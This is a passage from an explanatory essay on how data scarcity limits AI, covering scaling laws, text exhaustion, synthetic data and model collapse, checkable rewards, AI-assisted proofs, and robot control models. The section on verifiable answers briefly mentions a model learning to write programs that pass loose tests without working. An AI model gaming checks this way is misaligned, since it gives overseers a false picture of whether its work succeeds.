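Quadrupling the model and quadrupling the data take the same amount of computation, but the extra data lowers the loss more than twice as much. Even an infinitely large model trained on the original data would barely beat the small one trained on more data. The last row is probably optimistic, since the formula underestimates the loss of models with fewer than about 0.4 tokens per weight. If the original model had been trained on 2 trillion tokens, quadrupling the model would lower the loss by 0.061, compared with 0.026 for quadrupling the data.

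For a fixed computing budget, the best balance is about 20 tokens of training data per weight. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this ratio with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The older Gopher used the same budget but had 280 billion weights and about a quarter as much data. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla got 67.6 percent right and Gopher 60.0 percent. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed the ratio, but the best ratio depends on the training method. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that language models that generate text by diffusion need 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data for the same budget.

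The law describes training on plentiful data that the model sees only once. Bryant (2026) points out in *Practical Scaling Laws* that it does not distinguish new examples from repeated ones and cannot represent overfitting, in which a model memorises its examples and gets worse at new ones. It also predicts that loss grows without limit as the amount of data approaches zero, whereas a model that guesses evenly among 32,000 tokens has a loss of only 10.4. The law is therefore unreliable for exact numbers in fields with very little data.

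### Four kinds of scarcity

A field can be short of data for different reasons:

- The data may not exist. Nobody has recorded the effects of a policy that no government has tried, and until recently hardly anyone recorded robots' movements.
- The data may be private, like medical records or a company's emails.
- Labels may be expensive. A hospital may have a million scans but only a few thousand that specialists have examined for a particular disease. Many scientific datasets are small because each measurement takes an experiment.
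- The event may be rare. If one card payment in 100,000 is fraudulent, a million payments contain only about ten frauds.

*A Stargate for Data*, by willdepue, argues that today's systems nearly always underperform where data are private, expensive, undigitised or non-existent. Collecting more web pages does little to solve any of these problems. Language models have a further problem because the web is finite.

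### How long public text will last

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the supply of public text from the size of Google's index, which holds about 250 billion pages with about 7,000 bytes of plain text each. At about 4 bytes per token, that is roughly 440 trillion tokens. Their full estimate, which allows for uncertainty in each figure, is 510 trillion. They assume that 10 to 40 percent of this text is good enough to use, and that training on it repeatedly can be as useful as training on up to five times as much text. The research group Epoch AI puts the resulting effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

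In 2024 the largest training sets had around 10 trillion tokens and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. Four more years at this rate would bring them to about 330 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues therefore give 2028 as the median year for models to use up the stock of text, with a range from 2026 to 2032. In their first version, from 2022, they projected that high-quality text would run out by 2026 (Fortune, 2024).

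This trend implies about 58 trillion training tokens for 2026, but the figures published by late that year were lower. Meta trained Llama 2 on about 1.8 trillion tokens in 2023 and Llama 3 on 15.6 trillion in 2024, according to *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026). *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports more than 32 trillion, so the count has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since Llama 3. Still, good public text amounts to only 51 to 204 trillion tokens before any repetition, so DeepSeek's corpus is already equal in size to 16 to 63 percent of it.

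Growth in training compute suggests a similar date. Villalobos and colleagues expect the stock to run out when a training run reaches about 5 × 10²⁸ operations. The largest known run in a summary by Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶. At the recent growth rate of five times a year, a hundredfold increase takes just under three years. The 2028 forecast therefore remains plausible, while 2026 was too early for the models whose developers publish such figures, which several leading developers do not.

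Running out of data may also matter less than the scaling law implies. Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. One suspected reason is that other laboratories had better training methods.

Social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens of private text, but Villalobos and colleagues calculate that using all of it would delay the exhaustion of training text by only about a year and a half, because demand grows so fast. It would also violate users' privacy, and rival companies control different parts of the text. Paying people to write is even less practical. Ten million people typing full-time would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

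### Repeating the same data

The cheapest substitute is to train on the same text several times. Each pass teaches the model less than the one before, and a common formula for the effective amount of data is

D_eff = U × [1 + R*(1 − e^(−R/R*))]

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a constant that sets how quickly repeats lose their value. If R* is 4, three repeats make the text worth 3.1 times its size, and nine repeats make it worth 4.6 times its size. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains that such a formula has a ceiling, which in this case is five times the unique data. At the old growth rate of 2.4 times a year, a fivefold gain covers less than two years of growth in demand, and the 2028 forecast already includes that gain.

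Repeating the training data too many times makes a model worse. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) describes a model with 300 million weights that was trained repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens. Its loss fell at first and then rose as it overfitted, a pattern that the formula above cannot represent.

In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), a model with 400 million weights had only 0.4 billion tokens to train on, a twentieth of the recommended amount. About 14 passes over those tokens helped as much as 2.9 billion fresh tokens, roughly seven times as many. The model still averaged only 43.6 percent on nine tests of knowledge and common sense, compared with 48.4 percent for the same model trained on as much fresh text as it could use.

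### Synthetic data and model collapse

A model can also write training data for another model. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes how developers of a German language model for phones took 84 billion tokens of text with little educational value and had another model, Qwen3-8B, rewrite it in the style of textbooks, children's textbooks or blogs. A model trained only on the rewritten text did about as well as models trained on text that was better to begin with.

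The model doing the rewriting has to be good enough. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) found that one with a billion weights produced nothing useful, so some of the benefit probably comes from knowledge that the stronger model gained from human text. Using a stronger model suits developers who are catching up, such as the makers of the Korean model in *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), who generated part of their data with stronger open models. The developer of the strongest model has no stronger one to use.

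Model collapse is the gradual decline of models that train on the output of earlier models. It happens because errors accumulate. Suppose a model estimates a population's average height from n people, and its error has variance v. It then generates n artificial heights, and the next model trains only on those. The second estimate contains the first model's error plus a new one of the same size, so the variance doubles to 2v. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) also cites this doubling for a wide class of statistical models. If the process continues, the variance is 10v by the tenth model.

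Now suppose that each generation keeps all the earlier data and adds n artificial heights. The kth batch makes up only 1/k of the total, so the variance is

v × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²)

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times v. The errors still accumulate, but ever more slowly.

Much of the dispute about model collapse depends on this difference. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves for a simple statistical model that collapse is inevitable if synthetic data replace all the real data, and argues that keeping even 1 percent of the real data changes the outcome. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) finds that accumulating data avoids collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), however, warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can start a decline. *Position* (2025) argues that keeping a fixed share of real data is sufficient to prevent collapse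 but not strictly necessary.

The optimists are more likely to be right in practice, because developers have no reason to throw away their old human text. But a model can avoid collapse without improving. In the height example, every artificial batch made the estimate slightly worse because it contained only the model's earlier guesses. Synthetic data can improve a model only if it adds information from another source, such as a stronger model, a simulator or a check on the answers.

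### Simulation and transfer

A simulator's information comes from rules that programmers write down. Board games suit simulation best because their written rules are complete. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, and AlphaGeometry learned entirely from synthetic attempts at geometry problems. Simulation can also supply examples of rare events. A traffic simulator can produce thousands of crashes in a day, but a model trained on them learns the programmers' assumptions about how drivers react. If those assumptions are wrong, more simulated crashes make the model more confident without making it safer.

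Transfer from other kinds of data also has limits. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web's images are equivalent to about 300 trillion text tokens and its video to about 1,350 trillion. They conclude that this is too little to prevent a shortage, and vision may itself need more data as models grow. Code is closer to text, and earlier experiments they cite found that adding code could make up for losing as much as 75 percent of the text. But a model cannot learn from code or video how patients responded to a drug if nobody recorded it.

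### Answers that a computer can check

Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores for its own attempts. Suppose a model tries a problem eight times and a program accepts two of the answers. If correct answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the average score is 0.25. In a common version of the method, each attempt is weighted by how far its score is from the average. Training makes the two correct attempts more likely, with a weight of 0.75 each, and the six wrong ones less likely, with a weight of 0.25 each. People have to supply the problem and the checking program, but not a solution.

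The method fails if the problem is too hard. When all eight attempts score zero, none is better than average, so the model learns nothing. The method also fails if the check is too loose. If a model is scored on whether its program passes three tests, it can learn to write programs that pass those tests but don't otherwise work.

Loose checks are less of a problem in mathematics, because a proof checker examines every step. In Lean, the most prominent proof checker, a proof is written as code. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, one can write the numbers as 2a and 2b and rewrite 2a + 2b as 2(a + b). Lean accepts this step because it follows from an established rule of arithmetic, and it rejects any step that does not follow. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, notes that this check is far stricter than asking another language model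 whether the argument looks convincing. Proofs that pass can serve as new training data. Unlike the artificial heights, they add information, because Lean has filtered out the mistakes.

Lean cannot verify that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. A model could "prove" a famous conjecture by proving an easier statement with the same name, so people still have to check the statement itself.

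### The proofs of autumn 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. The fluid starts at rest, and a smooth outside force drives it into an ever smaller and faster vortex.

OpenAI's reported solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem relied on an unreleased model and a very large search. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that the company started with about 100 AI agents and went up to as many as 10,000, which worked for 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages. The work took millions of dollars of computing and produced about 130 billion tokens of output, whereas most large language models of early 2022 had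 trained on only about 300 billion tokens in total. According to an account quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), another model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and verifying it. Lean seems to have been used more to certify the finished argument than to guide the search.

Private human work may also have contributed. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had spent almost a year on closely related problems and kept their drafts in OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. OpenAI said its researchers and agents had not seen this work before its release, but could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

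On 20 November Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes months of repeated work with Anthropic's Claude under expert guidance. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Also on 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's.

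The Riemann proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean with no accompanying paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four checks, which volunteers completed within a day:

- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
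- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Mathematicians could therefore be confident in the proof before any of them understood it.

Expert guidance is not always necessary. In October OpenAI released several hundred results, most of which came from a single prompt. Torres counts 377, while Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, counts 706 significant results. But models still need human data in mathematics, even with automatic checking. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio observed that the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. The models needed that work as a starting point, even though no human had written the solution.

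### Where outcomes are slow, costly or disputed

Feedback on a medical treatment is slower and less certain than feedback on a mathematical answer. A patient may take months to recover, might have recovered anyway, and cannot also try the alternative. If a new treatment raised five-year survival from 80 to 82 percent, a trial would need about 6,000 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards, and it would take more than five years. A model practising on mathematics could have millions of answers checked in that time.

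In management, a company reorganises once, while its competitors and customers are changing too, so it is hard to tell from its profits whether the decision was right. In policy, people may disagree even when they have the data. If a higher minimum wage raises pay but eliminates some jobs, whether people consider it a success depends on how much weight they give to each effect.

Developers can score answers in these fields with ratings from people or other models, but the model being trained then learns what the raters like. One alternative is to grade each answer against a checklist. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal and colleagues, 2025) trained a model this way, with another model grading its answers against detailed criteria for each medical question. On HealthBench, which uses doctors' criteria to score responses in medical conversations, the trained model did better than one trained on a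 single overall rating. But the test resembles the training, since both grade answers against written criteria, and neither measures whether patients get better.

Another hope is that training on checkable tasks improves reasoning in general. Whether it does may depend as much on the training method as on the subject. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open-weight models trained to reason, and most of those that did well in mathematics failed to carry their gains over to other areas. They then trained versions of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone. The versions trained by reinforcement learning also improved in other areas, while those trained to copy worked solutions often lost general abilities.

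These were small models by the standards of late 2026, and most of the other areas, such as coding and science questions, also had checkable answers. Williams thinks models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Better reasoning could help a doctor's assistant notice a contradiction in a patient's notes or design a more informative trial. But it could not show which of two untested treatments works better, because that information does not exist until somebody treats patients and records the results.

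## Robot control

Robot control can reuse the transformer, and even a pretrained model, from language and vision, but much less data is available on movement. *Teach and Grow* (2026) points out that people had already written books, code and web pages for their own purposes before anyone trained a language model on them. But somebody has to run a robot or a simulator to record how hard a gripper pressed, whether the object slipped and how the robot recovered. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) estimates that Open X-Embodiment, a collection of robot recordings from many laboratories, contains about 1/200,000 as many tokens as the text used to train large language models. Most robot recordings also leave out touch, and recordings from one robot may not suit another with different joints or fingers.

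Robot control also tolerates less delay and error than text generation. A chatbot can take ten seconds to answer, but a robot carrying a tray needs new commands many times a second. Cameras do not measure friction or touch, and Goldberg and Euchner (2026), in *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap*, give this as one reason robotics has progressed so differently from chatbots. A 3-millimetre error hardly matters when a gripper reaches for a mug, but it can jam a plug. A robot that drops a glass cannot undo the damage, whereas a language model can discard a bad draft. Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models in Robotics*, list delay, scarce data and safety among the field's open problems.

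### From camera image to action chunk

ScaleVLA is a vision-language-action model that Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleVLA*, built to test how much a robot gains from a very large pretrained model. It works in four steps:

1. Cameras photograph the scene. An encoder turns the pictures into tokens, and the instruction, such as "plug in the charger", becomes text tokens.
2. A pretrained vision-language model, called the backbone, processes all the tokens together. ScaleVLA runs only the first half of the backbone's layers and takes a vector of 5,120 numbers for each token. The backbone never writes any text.
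3. A smaller network, the action head, combines these vectors with the current positions of the robot's joints. It starts from random numbers and turns them, in four flow-matching steps, into an action chunk, which is a short series of commands.
4. The robot carries out some of the commands, the cameras take new pictures, and the process starts again. In one set of tests, each chunk had 16 commands and the robot carried out eight of them.

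A command to a single robot arm can consist of just seven numbers. Three move the gripper, three rotate it, and one opens or closes it.

The model learns by imitating teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely while software records the images and commands. Training then adjusts the action head until its commands match the recorded ones. Yu and colleagues left the backbone's weights unchanged, so the model learned about objects and language only during the earlier pretraining.

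Chunks give the model time to compute. At 50 commands a second, a chunk of 30 keeps a robot moving for 0.6 seconds. ScaleVLA needs about 0.22 seconds to produce a chunk in simulation and 0.38 seconds on a real robot, so the next chunk can be ready before the current one runs out. But the last commands in a chunk are based on a picture taken more than half a second earlier, and the object may have slipped since then. *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents LingBot-VA 2.0, a model that reduces this problem. While the robot is still moving, the model predicts what the cameras will show, then corrects the prediction with the newest image. It can execute up to 225 steps a second.

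ScaleVLA's backbone has 552 billion weights, 276 times as many as the smallest one in the comparison, but it takes only 1.9 times as long to produce a chunk. The time grows much less than the size because the expert layers use only a fraction of the weights for each token and the backbone runs once per chunk. However, it needs four high-end graphics processors instead of one.

### How far pretraining transfers

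Yu and colleagues compared backbones of 2 billion to 552 billion weights, using the same action head and demonstrations for each. The table gives success rates in percent on two parts of LIBERO, a simulated benchmark. Goal tests whether the robot follows instructions, and Long requires several steps in a row.

| Demonstrations per task | Goal, 2 billion | Goal, 552 billion | Long, 2 billion | Long, 552 billion |
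|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 39.4 | 77.4 | 24.0 | 62.2 |
| 10 | 55.0 | 87.8 | 56.0 | 75.0 |
| 25 | 85.2 | 97.6 | 69.6 | 84.6 |
| 50 | 85.6 | 95.4 | 82.4 | 86.8 |

On Goal, the largest backbone did better with 10 demonstrations than the smallest did with 50 (87.8 against 85.6 percent). On Long, it needed 25 demonstrations to beat the smallest with 50. When both had 50 demonstrations on Long, the largest led by only about 4 points, so its size mainly helped here when demonstrations were scarce.

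The models performed much worse on LIBERO-PRO, which alters the surroundings or the objects without retraining the model. ScaleVLA's success rate on Goal fell from 96.8 percent to 47.8 percent in altered surroundings and to 56.4 percent with altered objects. Its average on LIBERO-PRO was 45.1 percent, compared with 31.3 percent for the best smaller backbone.

Size may not be the only reason for the difference. The 552-billion-weight backbone also comes from another developer, DeepSeek, has a different design, and receives more than twice as many tokens per observation. Among the smaller backbones, size made little difference in unfamiliar simulated kitchens, where all succeeded 22 to 26 percent of the time with 30 demonstrations, compared with 31 percent for ScaleVLA. On LIBERO-PRO, one backbone with 32 billion weights did worse than the 2-billion-weight model from the same family. The results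 are good evidence that the pretrained DeepSeek model helps, but weaker evidence that success rises steadily with size.

Yu and colleagues also had a two-armed robot pick up a phone charger, pass it from one arm to the other and plug it into a power strip. ScaleVLA succeeded in 9 of 10 trials and the 2-billion-parameter backbone in 4 of 10. Every failure happened during insertion. With only ten trials each, a gap at least this large would turn up about 6 percent of the time even if the two were equally good.

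A third system used the backbone of π0.5, a much smaller model from the company Physical Intelligence, already trained on large amounts of robot data. It succeeded in 8 of 10 trials. When the researchers moved the charger or the power strip, ScaleVLA succeeded in 8 of 15 trials, the π0.5 system in 7 and the system with the 2-billion-parameter backbone in 5. Pretraining on robot data therefore nearly made up for a backbone many times smaller.

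### GPT-6 Astra at the controls

A more radical approach does without a trained action head. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can look at camera images and write down where a gripper should go next, and ordinary control software then moves the joints. At least four groups tested this in the autumn of 2026:

- The Galbot Team (2026), in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, compared Astra alone with Astra supervising a trained robot model.
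- The Joint Research Team (2026), in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, looked for the upper limit of its abilities on 12 benchmarks and then tried eight real robots.
- Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, ran more than 2,000 trials without any trained robot model.
- He, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra*, had a wheeled robot press an elevator button.

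| Study | Success | Time | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galbot Team | 26% alone and 48% with a trained model on ten RoboDojo tasks; 98% and 92% on RoboLab | 40 seconds per decision in a walking test | 23 million alone, 12 million with a trained model (RoboDojo) |
| Joint Research Team | 82% on RoboDojo with demonstrations and extra steps; on real robots, 17 of 18 for moving rigid objects, 0 of 11 for inserting plugs | Nearly 1 hour on an easy benchmark, over 3 hours on RoboDojo with extra steps | 1 million on the easy benchmark |
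| Zhou and colleagues | 27% on RoboDojo, 76% on RoboTwin 2.0, 11% on tasks that need exact rotation; 40% on real robots | – | – |
| He and colleagues | 30 of 30 in simulation | 5 to 19 minutes on average | – |

The verdicts differ as much as the numbers. The Joint Research Team concludes that Astra has largely reached competence at physical tasks, though not practical usefulness, while Zhou and colleagues consider it far from consistently safe and reliable. Much of the disagreement comes from the test conditions. Three of the studies used RoboDojo, a demanding benchmark for two-armed robots in simulation, and their results line up by how much help Astra received:

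| Conditions on RoboDojo | Study | Success |
|---|---|---:|
| π0.5 alone | Joint Research Team | 6.9% |
| Astra alone, one movement per decision | Joint Research Team | 15.6% |
| Astra alone, ten selected tasks | Galbot Team | 26% |
| Astra alone | Zhou and colleagues | 26.9% |
| Astra with demonstrations | Joint Research Team | 29.7% |
| Astra with π0.5, ten selected tasks | Galbot Team | 48% |
| Astra with demonstrations and π0.5 | Joint Research Team | 54.2% |
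| Astra with demonstrations and up to ten times the steps | Joint Research Team | 81.9% |

Before the test, Astra analyzed recordings of each task and, with no change to its weights, wrote notes, example poses and small programs that it consulted during every attempt. This worked best when the test closely resembled the recordings. The extra steps let Astra detect a failed grasp and try again, and they roughly tripled its success. But the step limit did not count the time Astra spent reasoning, and failed attempts in simulation do no damage. On real robots, the Joint Research Team had no demonstrations and replaced the step limit with a time limit, normally an hour.

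The choice of tasks matters just as much. RoboLab consists mostly of moving objects from one place to another with one arm, and Astra alone succeeded in 49 of 50 trials. π0.5 had not been trained on these tasks and succeeded only 36 percent of the time by itself, so it was little help, and Astra probably used some of its decisions to correct bad suggestions. On RoboDojo, where π0.5 had trained on the tasks, it supplied coordinated movements that Astra could not easily produce, and it issued 86 percent of the joint system's commands. Zhou and colleagues built a benchmark specifically around turning and aligning objects, and Astra's success rate there fell to 11 percent.

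Many of the remaining failures involved checking the result. In one simulated task, Astra classified a mug as hanging on a peg because the handle overlapped the peg in the camera image, although the peg did not pass through the handle. In another, it tipped over a cup, set the cup upright and kept pouring, but could not put the spilled liquid back.

Speed is a further obstacle. In the Galbot Team's walking test, the model made 250 decisions to produce 30 seconds of movement. Each decision took about 40 seconds, so the test lasted nearly three hours, with the simulated physics paused while the model computed each decision. None of five attempts reached the goal. He et al. cut the time Astra took to press the simulated button from an average of 17 minutes without background information to a little over 5 minutes. They did this by giving it the images, commands and joint positions from one earlier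 success, which let it start from an arm position that had already worked. A written summary of the same success helped much less.

Dividing the Galbot Team's token counts by its successes gives about 87 million tokens per success for Astra alone and 26 million for Astra with π0.5. The Joint Research Team estimates a price of roughly $1 per million tokens, since nearly all of them are repeated input, which costs less. If that price holds for Galbot's runs, each success cost about $87 with Astra alone and $26 with π0.5. Token use fell by almost two thirds when Astra reviewed four of π0.5's proposed movements at a time instead of one, and the success rate rose slightly, from 23.6 to 25.8 percent. For now, Astra seems more useful as a slow supervisor of a fast controller than as the controller itself.

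### More data or a larger model?

*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model trained on more than 100,000 hours of recorded movements. To limit the cost, Xiaomi used only about 20,000 of those hours for its scaling tests. It pretrained a model with 5 billion weights on different amounts of this data, gave each version the same further training on robots, and tested each on four household jobs, such as putting away shoes. The training had covered these jobs, but not the rooms or objects used in the tests.

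Without the movement data, the model succeeded 26 percent of the time. Its success rate rose to 53 percent with 2,500 hours of data, 69 percent with 10,000 hours and 75 percent with 20,000 hours. Xiaomi also compared three model sizes at 20,000 hours. Success was 61 percent for the smallest model, 75 percent for the middle one and 79 percent for the largest, which has about four times as many weights as the smallest.

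Xiaomi concludes that data is the main bottleneck, because the error in predicting movements varied more with the amount of data than with the size of the model. The model also began to overfit when trained on 5,000 hours or less. The difference was smaller in the robot tests, where eight times as much data added 22 points and four times as many weights added 18. Data is probably the tighter limit, but larger models still seem useful.

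Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*, trained LingBot-VLA on about 20,000 hours of teleoperation with nine types of two-armed robot. On 25 tasks, success kept rising as they increased the data from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, with no sign of levelling off. They then fine-tuned the model on 130 demonstrations of each of 100 tasks and tested it on four types of real robot. It completed only 17 percent of the trials, compared with 13 percent for π0.5. On average it got about a third of the way through a task.

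The same model succeeded 87 to 89 percent of the time on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark. The tasks are different, so the gap does not measure the effect of simulation alone, but it shows that a model can score high in simulation and still often fail on real robots. The difference between Xiaomi's 75 percent and LingBot's 17 percent also means little, because one figure covers four jobs and the other a hundred. On RoboDojo, Xiaomi's model succeeded 13.9 percent of the time, the best result among the trained models in its comparison.

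Hours are a crude measure of robot training data, because the content of the recordings and how the model represents them can outweigh a large difference in quantity. *Rethinking Representations for World-Action Modeling* (2026) reports that a model trained on about 600 hours of robot demonstrations had an 8.3 percent success rate on RoboDojo, slightly higher than that of π0.5, which trained on over 10,000 hours.

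World models also appear to follow a scaling law. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained models of LeCun's type with 22 million to 8 billion weights on 23 public datasets, which contain 6,692 hours of recorded actions. Like Tong and colleagues' navigation model, these models plan by comparing the predicted results of possible movements with a picture of the goal. The prediction error follows

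L(C) = A × C^(α − γ ln C) + E

where C is the computation spent on training, E is the error that would remain with unlimited computation, and A, α and γ are fitted constants. If γ were zero, this would be an ordinary power law. In simulated kitchens, only models trained with more than 10²² operations could manage tasks that involved handling objects. Models with fewer than 2 billion weights often opened the gripper by accident after a successful grasp. A lower prediction error went along with more successful planning, so developers can use it to compare models before they spend time on robot tests.

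### Where the data could come from

Teleoperation gives the most direct data, because it records the commands of the robot that will do the work. But every hour of data occupies one robot and one person, and operators tend to repeat a narrow range of tasks in a few places. The recordings can also miss useful behaviour. Human operators usually watch the scene with their own eyes, so they rarely move the robot to give its cameras a better view. When the Joint Research Team asked Astra to put a flower in a vase, the gripper's own camera could not see the opening, so Astra moved the robot's free arm until that arm's camera had a clear view, then inserted the flower.

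People can record training data without a robot by doing ordinary jobs in a house or workshop with a handheld gripper and cameras. This allowed Xiaomi to collect 100,000 hours, while the reported figures for leading systems based on robot data are 10,000 to 20,000 hours, according to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). The recordings contain the gripper's path but not the joint movements that a particular robot would need to follow it. Xiaomi therefore added a second stage of about 10,000 hours, most of it from real robots.

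Video of people is even more plentiful, and some developers already use it in bulk. *UniWAM* (2026) lists about 5,000 hours of human hands at work and about as much robot data. Ordinary video contains no commands, so LingBot-VA 2.0 learns its own. One network compares two successive moments and compresses the change into a short vector, and a second network has to reconstruct the later moment from the earlier one and this vector. Because the vector is too short to hold the whole picture, it tends to keep what matters for movement. Zhang and colleagues report that the model can then learn a new task from 10 to 15 demonstrations, although video still does not show how hard a hand is gripping.

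Simulators record everything, including forces, and can run thousands of robots at once. They are weaker at modelling contact, because small errors in friction or flexible materials can change whether a grasp holds. They can be very useful for simple tasks. In tests by He and colleagues with a real robot, a record of one successful attempt in simulation halved the time Astra needed to reach an elevator button.

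The last possibility is to collect data from robots that are already earning money. The roboticist Ken Goldberg makes this case in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025). According to an abstract from NYU, the figure in the title is the words and images used to train a large vision-language model, converted into time. A rough calculation for Llama 3 gives a similar figure. Reading its 15.6 trillion training tokens at 250 words a minute, with three words for every four tokens, would take about 89,000 years without a break. Xiaomi's 100,000 hours come to about 11 years, or roughly 1/9,000 of Goldberg's figure.

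In a talk on *How to Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025), Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to make robots that are good enough to sell, then training on the data they record at work. Better robots would sell more widely and record more data. This adds data to the feedback loop between a technology and its users in Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model. A fleet of 100,000 robots working day and night would record 100,000 years of data in one year, though robots that only sort parcels would mainly record parcel sorting. Goldberg has a stake in the approach as chief scientist of two robotics companies.

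Elon Musk of Tesla and Jensen Huang of Nvidia are more optimistic and, according to The Robot Report, expect the approach that worked for chatbots to produce humanoid robots capable of surgery or factory work within a few years. The roboticist Daniela Rus responds to Goldberg more specifically. In MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, she argues that engineers cannot write down equations for tasks such as folding laundry, so robots have to learn them from data. Her argument implies a limit to conventional engineering, but collecting the data remains just as hard.

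The comparison in years may also exaggerate the gap. A robot with a pretrained backbone does not have to learn from its own experience what a charger looks like or what "plug in" means, and ScaleVLA needed only 10 demonstrations for some tasks. But these were familiar tasks in familiar surroundings. The gap matters most for reliability in new places, where ScaleVLA failed more than half the time.

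### The price of precision

Even in a fixed setting with a single task, the amount of data can get out of hand if the task requires precision. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, trained a simulated robot arm to push a square peg into a square hole and varied the clearance between the two. For each clearance they fitted

ln(1 − S) = a ln N + b

where S is the success rate and N is the number of demonstrations. For 90 percent success, the failure rate 1 − S is 0.1, and its natural logarithm is −2.303. Solving for N gives

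ln N = (b + 2.303) / (−a)

With a clearance of 10 millimetres, a is −0.72 and b is 5.08, so ln N is 10.25 and N is about 28,000.

| Clearance | a | b | Demonstrations for 50% success | Demonstrations for 90% success |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 mm | −0.72 | 5.08 | 3,000 | 28,000 |
| 7 mm | −0.58 | 4.40 | 6,500 | 104,000 |
| 5 mm | −0.35 | 2.83 | 24,000 | 2.3 million |

Halving the clearance from 10 to 5 millimetres multiplies the data needed for 90 percent success by about 80, because each extra demonstration helps less when the fit is tight. Halving the failure rate takes 2.6 times as many demonstrations at 10 millimetres and 7.2 times as many at 5 millimetres. If a demonstration took half a minute, 2.3 million demonstrations of this one task would take about 19,000 hours, nearly as long as LingBot-VLA's entire training set.

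These numbers are extrapolated far beyond the data. The training set sizes that Xu and colleagues give as examples range from 200 to 2,000 demonstrations, and each point in their fits comes from a single training run. If a were −0.36 instead of −0.35 at 5 millimetres, the estimate would fall from 2.3 million to 1.6 million. The study also took place entirely in simulation. The steep rise is more credible than any particular figure.

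Developers can avoid part of the problem by changing the system instead of collecting more demonstrations. Xu and colleagues estimate the tightest clearance a given setup could handle with unlimited data. The estimate was 2.35 millimetres for their standard setup and 3.85 millimetres without the robot's wrist camera.

Clearer demonstrations lowered it to 1.27 millimetres. The standard demonstrations came from a program that made two small corrections at the edge of the hole and succeeded about 98 percent of the time at 5 millimetres. A program that pushed the peg straight in succeeded only about half the time, but its successful attempts made better training data. The corrections were probably confusing to imitate because they paired nearly identical pictures with different movements.

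For the last few millimetres, a factory can also use conventional control, in which engineers calculate positions and forces from a model of the parts and the robot needs no demonstrations. A learned model could bring the plug to the socket, and a conventional controller could then insert it. Conventional control works best where engineers know the exact shape of every part, as on many assembly lines, but it is of little use for handling a pile of laundry.

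## Tables, weather, molecules and cells

Robotics is short of recorded data, but banks have kept tables of customers and loans for decades, and weather services have hourly archives covering the whole planet. In these fields, deep learning had to beat older methods that already worked. It has done so in weather forecasting and protein structure prediction, leads most benchmarks on business tables, and has only begun to outperform them in predicting how cells respond to genetic changes.

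### Business tables

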